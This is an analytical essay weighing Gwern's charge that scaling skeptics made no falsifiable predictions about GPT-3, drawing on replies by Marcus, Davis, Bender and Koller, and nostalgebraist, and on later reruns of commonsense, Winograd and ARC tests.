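# Gwern's charge that scaling skeptics made no falsifiable predictions about GPT-3

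## What Gwern charged, and what had happened

In May 2020, OpenAI announced GPT-3, then the largest neural network anyone had trained. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous writer and researcher Gwern Branwen (2020) tried to explain why it worked so well and what would follow. Most of the essay is about the model, but near the end he turned to the people who had expected such models to fail. He wrote that they had not foreseen GPT-3's success and had recorded no falsifiable predictions. He added that hardly any of them had admitted the mistake, and that some were already preparing excuses for when a model passed the next test.

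The targets were skeptics of scaling: people who held that enlarging existing neural networks would not produce understanding, reliable reasoning or general intelligence.

### GPT-3 and the idea behind it

A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text. Training adjusts the network's parameters, which are the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, until it assigns high probability to the continuations that people wrote. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion, about 117 times as many, and used a design that Gwern called "magnificently obsolete". He estimated that training it cost roughly $5 million.

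Gwern was most struck by few-shot learning. Researchers had usually adapted a model to a task by training it further on examples of that task. A user of GPT-3 could instead type a few solved examples into the prompt, such as English phrases with their French translations, add an unsolved one, and let the model continue the pattern with no change to its parameters. Gwern's list of what GPT-3 could do this way includes arithmetic, unscrambling anagrams and answering analogy questions from American college entrance tests. OpenAI had run 63 benchmarks, each with no examples, one example and a few, at eight model sizes, according to *Predictions for GPT-N*, a post that tries to extrapolate the results.

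The blogger nostalgebraist (2020), an enthusiastic user of GPT-2, wrote within days that GPT-3 was "just a bigger GPT-2". In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* (May 2022), Gwern recalled that the consensus had been disappointment, because a model over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 had made only moderate gains on benchmarks. He would have accepted nostalgebraist's description but drawn the opposite conclusion, that if a merely bigger model starts picking up tasks nobody trained it for, size can achieve what most researchers thought needed new ideas.

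The scaling hypothesis is that simple neural networks become steadily more intelligent as model size, data and computation grow, without new principles. Gwern distinguished this strong form from a weaker one that he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind. In the weaker form, researchers must still invent the parts of a mind one by one, though each part gets better with size.

Gwern argued that predicting text should lead to intelligence because a network can keep lowering its loss only by getting rare and subtle things right. He described the stages of training with figures meant only as illustration. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits of information to identify each character. Learning how often each letter occurs reduces that to about 5 bits, and learning to spell reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2 bits the sentences begin to make sense, while people achieve about 0.7. The remaining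 gap consists of details such as the pronoun in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things. Always getting that pronoun right, instead of choosing "he" or "she" at random, saves less than 0.02 bits per character, though any human reader would notice the difference. Mistakes about whether a character is still dead, or whether ice cream melts in a freezer, add even less to the loss.

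The argument implies that the loss can fall along a smooth, predictable curve while nobody knows which ability the next small drop will bring. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, another attempt at projection, also separates loss from ability, because benchmark tasks differ from the training task and the published scaling laws don't directly give scores on them. Much of the quarrel over who predicted what depends on whether a person means a forecast of loss or of capabilities.

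Gwern also admitted that this argument had never convinced him before GPT-3. It felt to him "too much like a magic trick". He had doubts that a skeptic could have shared. He thought the method might need more text than exists. He also thought the models might be too small by many orders of magnitude, or lack something that abstraction requires, and would level off at poor performance whatever anyone did.

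### The critics section

The essay has no single date. It began as the GPT-3 part of Gwern's newsletter *May 2020 News*, which now only points to the separate page, and he kept revising it. One passage is dated 26 October 2020, one footnote includes the phrase "as of December 2020", and an editor's note is dated 19 October 2025. In the section "Critiquing the Critics", a reference to January to March "of this year" places at least that part in 2020.

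Gwern begins by asking who in 2010 would have predicted that networks of 175 billion parameters would spontaneously develop such abilities. He answers "no one", then makes an exception for a few "diehard connectionists", believers in networks of simple units: Hans Moravec, Jürgen Schmidhuber, Ilya Sutskever, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei. His main example is Moravec, a pioneer who tied progress in AI to the price of computing. In 1998 Moravec expected affordable machines to reach the range between lizard and mouse during the 2010s and to rival a human sometime in the 2020s. Gwern compares this forecast with the date of AlexNet, the image-recognition network usually credited with starting the deep learning boom, which a graduate student trained in 2012 on two graphics cards with a list price of $500 each. In *30 Questions for Hans Moravec*, prepared in 2026, Gwern still writes of Moravec's "vindication".

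Moravec deserves the credit, since he gave dates and could have been badly wrong. But as Gwern reports it, he forecast the price of computing power and roughly what level of animal it would match, and did not mention few-shot learning. Gwern also drew up the list of prophets afterwards, from people who had turned out right, and he doesn't count those who believed as firmly in some other route to AI and turned out wrong. So the list shows that foresight was possible, but it is much weaker evidence that an observer in 2010 could have told which fanatics to listen to.

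Gwern makes his complaint about predictions partly through a set of questions in parentheses. He asks doubters whether they predicted, in writing, capabilities like GPT-3's, and whether this is how they would expect failure to look in the decades beforehand. He then asks, "What specific task, what specific number, would convince you otherwise?" These are good questions, but he puts them to anyone "still certain" that artificial general intelligence has a near-zero chance of arriving in the next few decades, a narrower group than the surrounding section suggests. A person could doubt that scaling alone would produce general intelligence without sharing that certainty.

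The rest of the complaint is rhetoric about tone. Gwern describes a "voice of authority", which he also hears in "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", a 1940 *Scientific American* article that dismissed the possibility of an atomic bomb after the British bomb project had already begun. According to Gwern, people who speak in this voice urge calm, consider only how a new idea might fail, and regard drawing lines on graphs as numerology. Nobody may ask them what fact would change their minds. The line most relevant to the charge reads: "The voice does not issue any numerical predictions (which could be falsified)."

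Gwern's portrait of the skeptics is funny and recognisable, but it is weak evidence because he quotes nobody in AI speaking this way. He also says that eminent people made "projections of failure" in 2014, 2015 and 2016, "and they were wrong". That is hard to reconcile with his complaint that they said nothing falsifiable, since a prediction that turned out wrong must have been falsifiable. The charitable reading is that the skeptics said things like "brute force will not work", which looked wrong after GPT-3, but never defined "work", so they could later say they had meant something else. If that is what he means, he needs to quote their original claims alongside their later excuses.

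Gwern is more careful about admissions of error. He writes that he is "aware of few" who issued a mea culpa, which is a claim only about what he has read. His footnote to that sentence makes a better argument. It quotes the physicist Richard Feynman on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Managers had taken earlier flights that survived unexpected damage as proof of safety, when the damage showed that they did not understand their equipment. Gwern applies this to experts overtaken by a technology. He thinks they can be forgiven for having dismissed it, but that it is a serious fault to be unable to explain why it improved so fast and still assume that it will soon stop.

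Gwern does name a critic when he charges skeptics with making excuses. A footnote claims that GPT-3 and T5, a Google language model, had made "people like Gary Marcus" nervous about WinoGrande. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a prominent critic of deep learning. WinoGrande is a large collection of Winograd schemas, questions about which noun a pronoun refers to, designed to require common sense. According to the footnote, such critics had begun to explain why the schemas were never good measures of intelligence, "because intelligence, of course, is whatever AI can't do yet".

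The footnote is undated and apparently refers to two papers that Marcus co-wrote. *A Review of Winograd Schema Challenge Datasets and Approaches* (Kocijan, Lukasiewicz and colleagues) came out in April 2020, a month before GPT-3, so GPT-3 cannot have prompted it, although T5 and similar models could have. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) came out well over a year after the original essay. Whether either paper amounts to an excuse depends on what its authors had said about the test beforehand.

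Gwern's case against named, living skeptics therefore rests entirely on one footnote about one man and one test, as the body of the section names none. Another footnote quotes at length the computer scientist Jim Gray, a doubter who wrote in 1999 that the software then running on supercomputers was "not on a track to pass the Turing Test in the next decade". Gray's prediction had a deadline, and it held. Gwern agrees that the software of 1999 was going nowhere, and objects only to Gray's conclusion that the field needed some radical new idea. In another footnote he attacks a 2020 paper by Thompson and colleagues on the computational limits of deep learning, whose curves he thought worthless. The paper did give numerical estimates, though Gwern thought they were far too high, and he may have been right.

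### What silence costs, and what surprise does not

Suppose the charge is true and the skeptics never said what would count against them. How much should that matter? Gwern's summary at the head of the essay contains the answer in compressed form: AI researchers would "make the same public statements if the scaling hypothesis were true or not". Probability theory makes the point exact. Write *S* for the scaling hypothesis and *E* for the event that an expert calls scaling a dead end. After hearing *E*, a listener should hold

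odds of *S* after *E* = odds of *S* before × P(*E* | *S*) / P(*E* | not *S*)

If the expert would say the same thing in either case, the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1, and the listener has learned nothing. A view that rules out no result also gains no support when results come in, because none of them could have counted against it. Its holder can also decide after each new model that this was not the sort of success he meant. These are real weaknesses, but they don't raise the odds of *S*. A fraction of 1 leaves those odds unchanged, so badly defended skepticism may still be correct.

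Failing to predict an event is a different and less serious fault. An outcome refutes a view only if the view ruled it out. Someone who thought that larger networks would never reason reliably had not ruled out poems or anagrams, so GPT-3 could produce both without contradicting that view. The skeptic's view still becomes less credible relative to that of any rival who expected the result. To use invented numbers, if believers in scaling gave an 80% chance that a model of GPT-3's size would keep improving on trend, and skeptics gave 40%, the improvement doubles the odds in favour of scaling. A listener who had put the odds at four to one against scaling would move to two to one against, which is a large shift for one experiment but leaves him a skeptic.

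How large the shift should have been depends on what the believers had said beforehand. Gwern writes in the essay's first paragraph that GPT-3's continued gains surprised most people, "including myself". He later explains that he had expected a model nearer 100 billion parameters. From the results of earlier large models, including Microsoft's 17-billion-parameter Turing-NLG, he had gathered that the curves "had started to bend" and that further scaling beyond that size might be hard to justify. When he first came across the whole idea in 2004, he thought it smacked of numerology. He writes of its advocates, "I have to admit, I was wrong and they were right."

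Gwern told the story again in the *Dwarkesh Patel Interview*, recorded in August 2024. He calls GPT-3 "the crucial test" because the paper should have been unimpressive if scaling were bogus. That is the kind of condition he wanted from the skeptics, but he was describing it four years after the result. He also says that the commentators who missed GPT-3 shared "the basic error I was making about algorithms being more important than compute". He says he wrote the essay in anger, after opening Twitter and finding people who took the GPT-3 paper as proof that scaling worked badly.

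Gwern asks in the essay whether anyone predicted, quantitatively, that this would happen where it did, and answers, "Not that I know of." That answer bears on believers in scaling as much as on their critics. Judging the graphs by eye, he guesses that benchmarks like WinoGrande would be solved by the time models reached 10 trillion parameters, but he says he does not know what abilities a still larger model would gain. In a footnote from December 2020, he complains that almost no researcher will say which abilities future models will have, or at what size. He adds, without exempting the connectionists, that "no one is on record successfully predicting GPT-2 or GPT-3's specific capabilities".

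## How the skeptics answer

Gary Marcus, whom Gwern had accused of preparing excuses, answered the charge in June 2022 in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, a reply to the blogger Scott Alexander. Alexander had described a cycle in which a company releases a model that does amazing things, and somebody, usually Marcus, shows that it fails at trivial tasks and says that those tasks take real intelligence. Then a bigger model does them, and the critics look for slightly harder ones. Marcus conceded that things had often gone roughly that way, but denied that this made him wrong.

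### Examples of a general fault

Alexander had rerun prompts that Marcus published in August 2020 with Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University. In *GPT-3, Bloviator*, Marcus and Davis (2020) had GPT-3 continue the openings of everyday stories. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice, sniffs it but smells nothing, and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, a lawyer with a stained suit decides to wear a bathing suit to court, and the bailiff shows him in.

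Marcus and Davis offered these stories as symptoms. They thought that GPT-3 learns how words go together but not about the things they describe, so it will keep making mistakes even if nobody can predict which sentences will cause them. In 2022 Marcus listed six problem areas: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. The 2020 article lists psychological reasoning instead of practical reasoning, which slightly weakens the argument that the list never changed. He added that the goalposts were all in *Rebooting AI*, his 2019 book with Davis, which went to press before they had heard of GPT-2.

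He conceded that "for any given example, the probability of a correct answer has gone up", but saw no change in kind. Davis also objected that Alexander had rerun only prompts that the old version got wrong, so he could not have noticed any that got worse. That method can show progress where there is none. Suppose a model has a random 50% chance of answering any question correctly. If someone asks it again only the questions it got wrong, it will get about half of them right, even though the model hasn't changed.

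Marcus partly specified what result would show that the general fault had gone. He bet that if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and if it was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. He named a model, a kind of failure and a time limit, which is more than Gwern thought skeptics would offer.

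Marcus's prediction is still too loose to settle much. He put no number on "lots", and he allowed that breaking GPT-4 might take three paragraphs of prompt where one had been enough. If a system is right 98% of the time, two experts who try 500 questions in a day will find about ten failures, and a tired person might do no better. A fairer test would fix the questions beforehand and compare the model's error rate with that of people, but Marcus proposed no such rate. He wrote of the models' weak grasp of the world, "If that ever changes, I can retire," but he didn't say how anyone could tell that it had changed.

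Alexander replied on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in *Somewhat Contra Marcus on AI Scaling*. By his rough comparison of sizes, a system 100,000 times smaller than the brain could sort of reason, and one only 1,000 times smaller did noticeably better. He could not see how anyone could conclude from that progression that no system of this kind would ever work. He is right about the progression, but Marcus's case rested on how the models learn. Marcus thought the better scores came from more data about how people use words, and Alexander's trend does not rule that out.

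Both camps also had a rule for discounting results that went against their view. Marcus and Davis got GPT-3 to answer the juice question correctly by turning it into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They gave the success little weight because a user cannot know in advance which wording will work. Gwern, in a footnote to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, held that generated text can show that a model knows something, but not that it doesn't. Anyone who applied both rules strictly would learn nothing from GPT-3's answers, whether correct or incorrect.

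The rules do fit different questions, since a model may have knowledge and still use it unreliably. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* (2022) quotes the economist Gary Smith, who asked GPT-3 four times whether it is safe to walk downstairs backwards with closed eyes. It answered yes twice, no once, and "That depends. Do you have a TV?" once. Rewording cannot explain the inconsistency, because Smith asked the same question each time.

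### Meaning and performance

In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding, 2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller claimed that no amount of text could supply meaning. They were not replying to Gwern, and they tried their sample prompts on GPT-2 in December 2019, months before GPT-3 appeared.

Bender and Koller use "form" for anything observable about language, such as marks on a page, bytes or movements of the mouth. They define meaning as a relation between form and something outside language, written as a set *M* of pairs (*e*, *i*), where *e* is an expression and *i* is an intention that a speaker can use it to convey. Understanding means getting from *e* to *i*. A system that learns only to predict text is trained on many expressions but no intentions, so they conclude that it cannot learn which intentions go with which expressions, however long it trains.

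They illustrate this with an octopus. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate islands and send each other messages by underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, gets good at predicting B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk without trouble. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus can reply "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to write that in reply to similarly worded messages. But then a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon. The octopus has never encountered a stick or a bear, so it has nothing useful to send.

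If this is purely a claim about meaning, it doesn't predict any test score, so no score can refute it. But then nobody can use it to predict what the next model will fail to do.

Bender and Koller did mean their argument to have consequences for how models behave. They wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test". That asserts only that at least one such test exists, so a model could pass a thousand tests without refuting it. Julian Michael (2020), in *To Dissect an Octopus*, points out how weak this claim is, and thinks its weakness partly explains why neither side could persuade the other with evidence.

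Bender and Koller came closer to naming a result that would refute them when they discussed translation. Some systems learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no paired sentences. Bender and Koller wrote that if these systems ever matched the accuracy of those trained on paired sentences, that would seem to contradict their conclusion. In the next sentence, they added that such a result might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding.

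Bender and Koller are less guarded in their appendices. Asked what to do about a bear, GPT-2 gave advice such as punching it with a stick and running to the store. Given "Three plus five equals", it answered seven, six, ten and five, and once gave no number at all. Bender and Koller wrote that this sum was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM", meaning any model that learns only by predicting text. Gwern ran several of their prompts on GPT-3, which got the arithmetic right and, with some coaxing, gave reasonable-sounding advice about the bear. The skeptics had therefore made at least one falsifiable prediction about a specific task, but it was wrong.

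In a reply that named Gwern, Michael argued that the bear stood for any new emergency a person can think through, and that a model does not show this ability by imperfectly reproducing National Park Service advice. He added that Gwern had needed to engineer the prompt, so GPT-3 would be little help in a crisis.

Michael also saw the difficulty with this defense. GPT-2 learned to continue web text, and web text that begins with a sum doesn't always continue with the right answer. One of its continuations turned into a scene with Elsa and Olaf from *Frozen*. Its failures were poor evidence about what it could do, so he told readers who dismissed GPT-3's successes to treat the failures just as skeptically. "Beware of grand excuses that allow you to ignore evidence you don't like," he wrote. His point is consistent with probability theory, since if a failure raises the odds of a thesis, a success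 must lower them, at least a little.

Michael also challenged the argument's central premise. Bender and Koller had imagined a model that reads all the Java code on GitHub, with no examples of what the programs do when they run, and then has to run one. They admitted that real code includes unit tests, which check that a function returns a certain output for a certain input, but thought a human developer would have to equip the model to interpret them. Michael replied that a model trying to predict the next symbol in such a test already has to work out what the function returns. If so, text contains some of the outside information that Bender and Koller say it lacks, and a powerful learner might need very little more. Their argument exempts systems that also learn from photographs, or from data that label how one text relates to another.

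### When a test may be retired

Critics sometimes have good reason to drop a test after a model passes it, because the test was bad. Gwern's gibe that intelligence is whatever AI can't do yet makes such critics out to be sore losers. BERT, an earlier language model from Google, had done surprisingly well on a test of reasoning about arguments. Niven and Kao, whose 2019 study Bender and Koller cite, added copies of the questions with one part negated, so that words that had hinted at the right answer no longer did, and BERT's score fell to chance.

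Anyone could have passed with the same trick, including a student or a program with hand-written rules, and the test would have been just as worthless as a measure of their reasoning. A critic can honestly retire a test only if his reason for doubting it applies to whoever passes. He should preferably give that reason beforehand, because he may have gone looking for a flaw he finds only after an unwelcome result. Bender and Koller warned in advance that if a system scores higher than the rate at which human annotators agree with one another, the test probably contains statistical patterns that have nothing to do with meaning.

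Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose the Winograd Schema Challenge (WSC), met only half the condition. At a symposium in 2015, Michael heard someone ask her what to conclude if a statistical learning system passed. She replied, "then the WSC is not the test we thought it was." She said this before GPT-3, so she can't be accused of changing her standard in response to it. But in the reply Michael reports, she identified no flaw in the questions and only ruled out a pass by one kind of system. If she would have accepted the same score from another kind of system, no score could have counted in a statistical system's favor. Michael calls her prescient because researchers later found exploitable patterns in the questions, but he warns that someone who always answers this way shuts out all evidence. The patterns are a good reason to drop the test, regardless of what she said in 2015.

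A pass would also be invalid for any test-taker, human or model, that had seen the questions beforehand. *Is Open AI cooking the books on GPT-3?* raises the suspicion that OpenAI had patched failures after critics published them, and Marcus wondered whether some of his examples had entered training data that he could not inspect. A skeptic can easily address this by writing new questions of the same kind and announcing beforehand what score would satisfy him.

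### Access to GPT-3

The skeptics had a real grievance about access. Marcus and Davis asked OpenAI for GPT-3 in 2020. Greg Brockman, the company's chief technology officer, replied that OpenAI would be sure to invite them, and with priority, but that it would take some time. The invitation never came, and they had to wait until OpenAI opened the model to everyone in November 2021. In the meantime, a colleague with access, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts for them. Marcus and Davis published the results of all 157 tests in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. Summers-Stay had run all but nine of the tests at two settings, one that always returns the continuation GPT-3 rates most probable and one that allows some variation.

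People with their own access to GPT-3 could test it much more freely. A user in *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?* reported "amazingly coherent answers" after rerunning about one input in every four or five. Marcus relied on people who were doing him a favor, and he did not like to ask too much of them. He wrote that testing on such terms could yield only "a pretty good hunch".

This excuses individual examples that did not hold up. It is a weaker excuse for the lack of numbers, because 157 questions are enough to estimate a model's error rate on questions of that kind to within about 8 percentage points. It also does not address Gwern's main complaint, which was about what skeptics had said before GPT-3 existed. Outsiders who believed in scaling had no access then either, and nobody needs access to make a forecast.

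### An argument from the numbers

nostalgebraist, who had called GPT-3 just a bigger GPT-2, argued from OpenAI's own results. His post *GPT-3: a disappointing paper* (2020) was not a reply to Gwern. He complained that OpenAI had made much of few-shot learning while hardly examining it. He found only two graphs that varied the number of examples in the prompt, and in one of them the score rose between no examples and one, then stayed nearly flat. For arithmetic, OpenAI had supplied 50 solved problems. He asked what the fiftieth could tell a model that the forty-ninth had not, since nobody who can add needs 50 examples.

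Nostalgebraist also praised one result, which he thought more remarkable than most but OpenAI had treated as minor: GPT-3 could read the definition of an invented word, such as "farduddle", and use the word in a sentence. Marcus had criticized GPT-2 on this kind of task. OpenAI reported six successes in six tries, and nostalgebraist wanted to know why it hadn't run a proper experiment.

In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, Gwern used the title of nostalgebraist's post as a label for the general disappointment of 2020. That is a little unfair, since nostalgebraist was disappointed in the paper and thought it might be hiding a much better model. He compared OpenAI to people who find a superintelligent alien and report only the IQ score it gets while blind drunk and playing eight games of chess.

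nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, did take on Gwern by name. He agreed that the loss would keep falling as models grew, and that a model which had mastered every pattern in human text would have a large fraction of human abilities. His doubt was about speed. A noticeable gain in intelligence might take one more factor of ten in scale, or it might take a hundred of them, and he did not think the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 had shown which. On most tasks GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well as a version of BERT 500 times smaller that researchers had trained further on each task. Either prompts were hiding most of what GPT-3 could do, or the extra size had bought very little.

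If prompts were hiding GPT-3's abilities, scaling had worked better than the scores showed. The weak scores therefore left the scaling hypothesis open, which is roughly what nostalgebraist said. He did predict that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not, and that GPT-4 would still produce stories in which Dumbledore dies and later turns up alive, only less often.

He also reassessed his claims in public, which Gwern had seen few critics do. In a later review beneath the 2020 post, he stood by most of it, including the complaints that OpenAI's talk of "meta-learning" had confused people and that the paper mostly reproduced what BERT could already do. He withdrew his remark that it was about the least interesting paper of its kind imaginable, because it was worth knowing what happens at such a scale even if nothing new does. He said he had been too confident that large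 models are fundamentally like small ones, though he still believed it. He admitted he had also assumed that nobody would use few-shot prompts in practice, and had been "blindsided" when OpenAI decided to sell access to GPT-3 on that basis. He added dated corrections to the 2021 essay as well. It had said that abilities almost never appear suddenly as models grow, and in November he noted that early results from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, included two on which they had.

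## What became of the skeptics' tests

Gwern said that critics were already preparing excuses for the next test a machine passed. Several of their tests are now old enough for us to check this claim. A critic moves the goalposts by replacing a test with a harder one because a machine has passed it, so we need to look at both the scores and how the critic responded to them.

### Marcus and Davis's prompts

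In January 2020, four months before GPT-3, Marcus published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 had failed, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. Given a sentence about putting two trophies on a table and adding another, GPT-2 gave the total as "five trophies". It put the total number of cookies on four plates that held one each at 24, and it wrote that someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English. It was about 20.6% accurate on a pilot benchmark that Marcus had presented the month before. He took these results as a sign that it was time to consider "investing in different approaches".

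In *My Bet*, Alexander (2022) gave nine of these prompts to an improved GPT-3 and counted five to seven right answers, depending on how strictly they are graded. He had picked prompts that GPT-2 failed, but chance improvement on a second try hardly explains the result. If GPT-2 had a 20.6% chance of answering each prompt correctly, it would get about two of the nine right on average in a second try, and five or more only about 2% of the time.

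Some of the remaining errors came from the wording of the prompts. GPT-3 still gave "Spanish" as the language a person from Trenton, New Jersey, speaks fluently. Alexander thought this a sensible guess, since Americans rarely mention that they are fluent in English. When he asked instead for the person's most likely first language, GPT-3 output "English." Gwern, in his notes on GPT-3's creative writing, reported a larger effect on Word in Context, a benchmark for judging whether a word has the same sense in two sentences. GPT-3 had scored below chance in OpenAI's paper, and better prompts raised its score above 70%.

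The August 2020 prompts, from which *GPT-3, Bloviator* drew its examples, are harder to interpret. Marcus and Davis ran 157 tests on about 80 distinct examples and graded 71 as successes, 70 as failures and 16 as flawed. They rightly called these totals "essentially meaningless", because they had written the prompts to be difficult and tried them first on AI Dungeon, a game that ran on a version of GPT-3. Whenever the game gave a reasonable answer, they discarded the prompt without recording it. The game had therefore already failed on every prompt that remained, yet GPT-3 succeeded in 45% of the tests. The game's version may have been weaker, but one failure was clearly poor evidence that the next attempt would fail.

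Alexander reran six of the published failures in the same post and scored four of the new answers as right. For a table too wide for a doorway, the old GPT-3 had sawed a door in half, while the new one took the legs off the table. In the cranberry juice test, the person no longer died from grape juice. Alexander gave half credit for the lawyer test, because the new answer treated a bathing suit as wrong for court but suggested the judge might excuse it. The sixth answer was wrong, adding "He will like a bottom" to Penny's advice that a friend shouldn't buy Jack a top because he already has one.

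This time the selection that Davis objected to matters a good deal. With an unchanged 50% chance on each prompt, six reruns would give three passes on average, and the chance of four or more would be

(15 + 6 + 1) / 64 = 22/64, or about 34%.

Four passes out of six would therefore be unremarkable for an unchanged model. The original GPT-3 had already passed two of the six, the table story and one about stirring lemonade with a cigarette, though it passed each at only one of Summers-Stay's two settings.

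Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, avoided the problem by also rerunning the successes. They graded 40 of the 80 examples as successes, 32 as failures and 8 as flawed. The success rate had risen from 45% to 50%, which they called only a slight improvement, and some answers had got worse. For example, given the prompt "There are six frogs on a log. Two leave, but three join," GPT-3 had correctly answered seven in 2020 but now answered five. On Alexander's six stories, one of them slightly reworded, they recorded three successes, two failures and one flawed answer.

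Their rerun can't settle the matter either. With samples this small, the results fit any true change from a loss of about 9 percentage points to a gain of about 18. They also graded strictly, failing a dog-adoption story that was "doing great" until its last sentence, in which the dog becomes best friends with a girl who is allergic to it. They acknowledged that the 2022 version gave far fewer bizarre answers, but their three-grade scale barely reflects that. "You are now dead" counts as a failure, and a remark that the juice won't taste great counts as flawed. They also had no human score for comparison. Alexander tried the 15 questions from his post on a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%.

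*GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* (2023) reports the next rerun, which was less ambiguous because GPT-4 answered all 15 prompts correctly. A model with an even chance on each would do that once in 32,768 attempts on average. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more ...*, had doubted that each new GPT would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis found in the last, but GPT-4 did avoid them, at least on these 15 prompts.

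However, the prompts had been online for up to three years, so GPT-4 may have been trained on them. One commenter reworded a couple of them and saw no drop in performance. Another pointed out that the web pages containing the prompts mostly gave GPT-3's wrong answers, so copying from them would not have helped. Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about GPT-4's training that "we don't know what explains its success". That is fair, but it applies equally to anyone who says the success came from memorised examples.

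In Alexander's cycle, critics move the goalposts by responding to each success with slightly less trivial tasks. Marcus and Davis didn't do this in 2022. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments*, Davis (2022) told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday and asked when it would be alive again, a question no harder than the one about grape juice. GPT-3 reasoned that someone must bury the cow and a new one must be born, and concluded that the earliest date was nine months away. Davis admitted that his examples were "somewhat cherry-picked for failure", and when he asked instead whether the cow would ever be alive again, GPT-3 correctly said no.

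Davis also reused some of his old problems. A question about what an astronaut on the Moon sees during an eclipse appears in both of his 2022 lists. Davis and Aaronson (2023) gave eclipse problems to GPT-4 with plug-ins for calculation.

By 2025, Gwern's charge fits Marcus better. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a February 2025 post by the writer Benjamin Todd, describes Marcus's latest tests. Marcus had asked ChatGPT for a table of every US state with its population, area and median income, and for a count of the vowels in the names of Canadian provinces. Unlike the grape juice question, these are tasks on which a careful adult could easily make a mistake. The free version of ChatGPT left out several states. Todd gave the first task to o1, a newer model that cost $20 a month, and it listed all fifty. It also counted vowels correctly when he asked about the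 states instead of the provinces.

Alexander acknowledged that correcting a mistake doesn't refute Marcus's view of language models. ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s, would still have no real intelligence if someone patched it to notice when a user said hello twice. But by the same reasoning, the mistake was never good evidence for Marcus's view, and Marcus had used such mistakes as his main evidence since January 2020.

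### Winograd schemas

The Winograd schemas are a better test of Gwern's accusation, because their designers said beforehand what they were for. A schema is a pair of sentences that differ by a word or two, which changes what a pronoun refers to. The usual example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big." Here "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is replaced with "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The two sentences share nearly all their words, so statistics about which words occur together should be little help, while people can easily answer from everyday experience.

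The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the challenge in 2011 as an alternative to the Turing test, and described it more fully in a 2012 paper with Davis and Morgenstern. Marcus recommended it to readers of *The New Yorker* in 2013. Guessing scores 50%, and in a 2016 contest the best program scored 58% on a preliminary round of similar pronoun questions.

*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* recounts that three years later, by 2019, language models with further training on such questions were getting more than 90% right. According to OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, the model scored between 88% and 90% on a set of 273 schemas without further training. OpenAI suspected that almost half of these schemas had appeared in the training text, but the score on the rest was only 2.6% lower.

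Models took longer to match people on WinoGrande. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI built it in 2019 with about 44,000 questions and filtered out those whose wording gave the answer away. People score 94%. GPT-3 scored 70% with no examples in the prompt and 78% with several, and OpenAI reported 87.5% for GPT-4 in 2023. Google's ST-MoE, a 269-billion-parameter model trained further on the task, had already passed the human score in 2022. If one allows that extra training, Gwern was too cautious in guessing that models would beat such benchmarks by the time they reached 10 trillion parameters.

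Gwern's footnote about nervous critics gets the order of events wrong. Models had beaten the original Winograd schemas before GPT-3 existed, and neither Marcus nor Davis made WinoGrande. Marcus and Davis also put the word "defeat" in the title of their paper on the schemas, which makes the charge of evasion odd. Davis was just as plain in June 2022, when he left Winograd schemas out of his list of failures because he "was confident that GPT-3 would do well" on them.

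The footnote is still partly right. The designers had chosen sentences that they thought statistical methods could not easily resolve, and systems that learned from the statistics of text resolved them. Either those systems had acquired some common sense or the schemas did not require it. The skeptics chose the second explanation, which protected their general view, but their prediction had failed either way.

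The skeptics did have some independent evidence against the Winograd schemas. GPT-3 handled pronouns very well, but it also answered that a dead cow would be alive again in nine months. Given both results, a person can reasonably conclude that the schemas measure less than Levesque had hoped, without believing that intelligence is whatever AI can't do yet. But that argument depends on models continuing to fail at simple everyday questions, and it grew weaker once GPT-4 answered most of them.

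### ARC-AGI

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus in November 2019, six months before GPT-3. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, such as filling enclosed areas or continuing a pattern. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, getting every cell right. Chollet held that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system learns new skills, so a high score gained by practising similar tasks is weak evidence of intelligence. He designed the puzzles to differ from one another and to require almost no prior knowledge.

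In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, Gwern complained that standard benchmarks missed GPT-3's flexibility and suggested that something like Chollet's corpus might capture it. Chollet's test is unusually good evidence because a skeptic wrote it and a leading believer in scaling endorsed it before any language model could do it.

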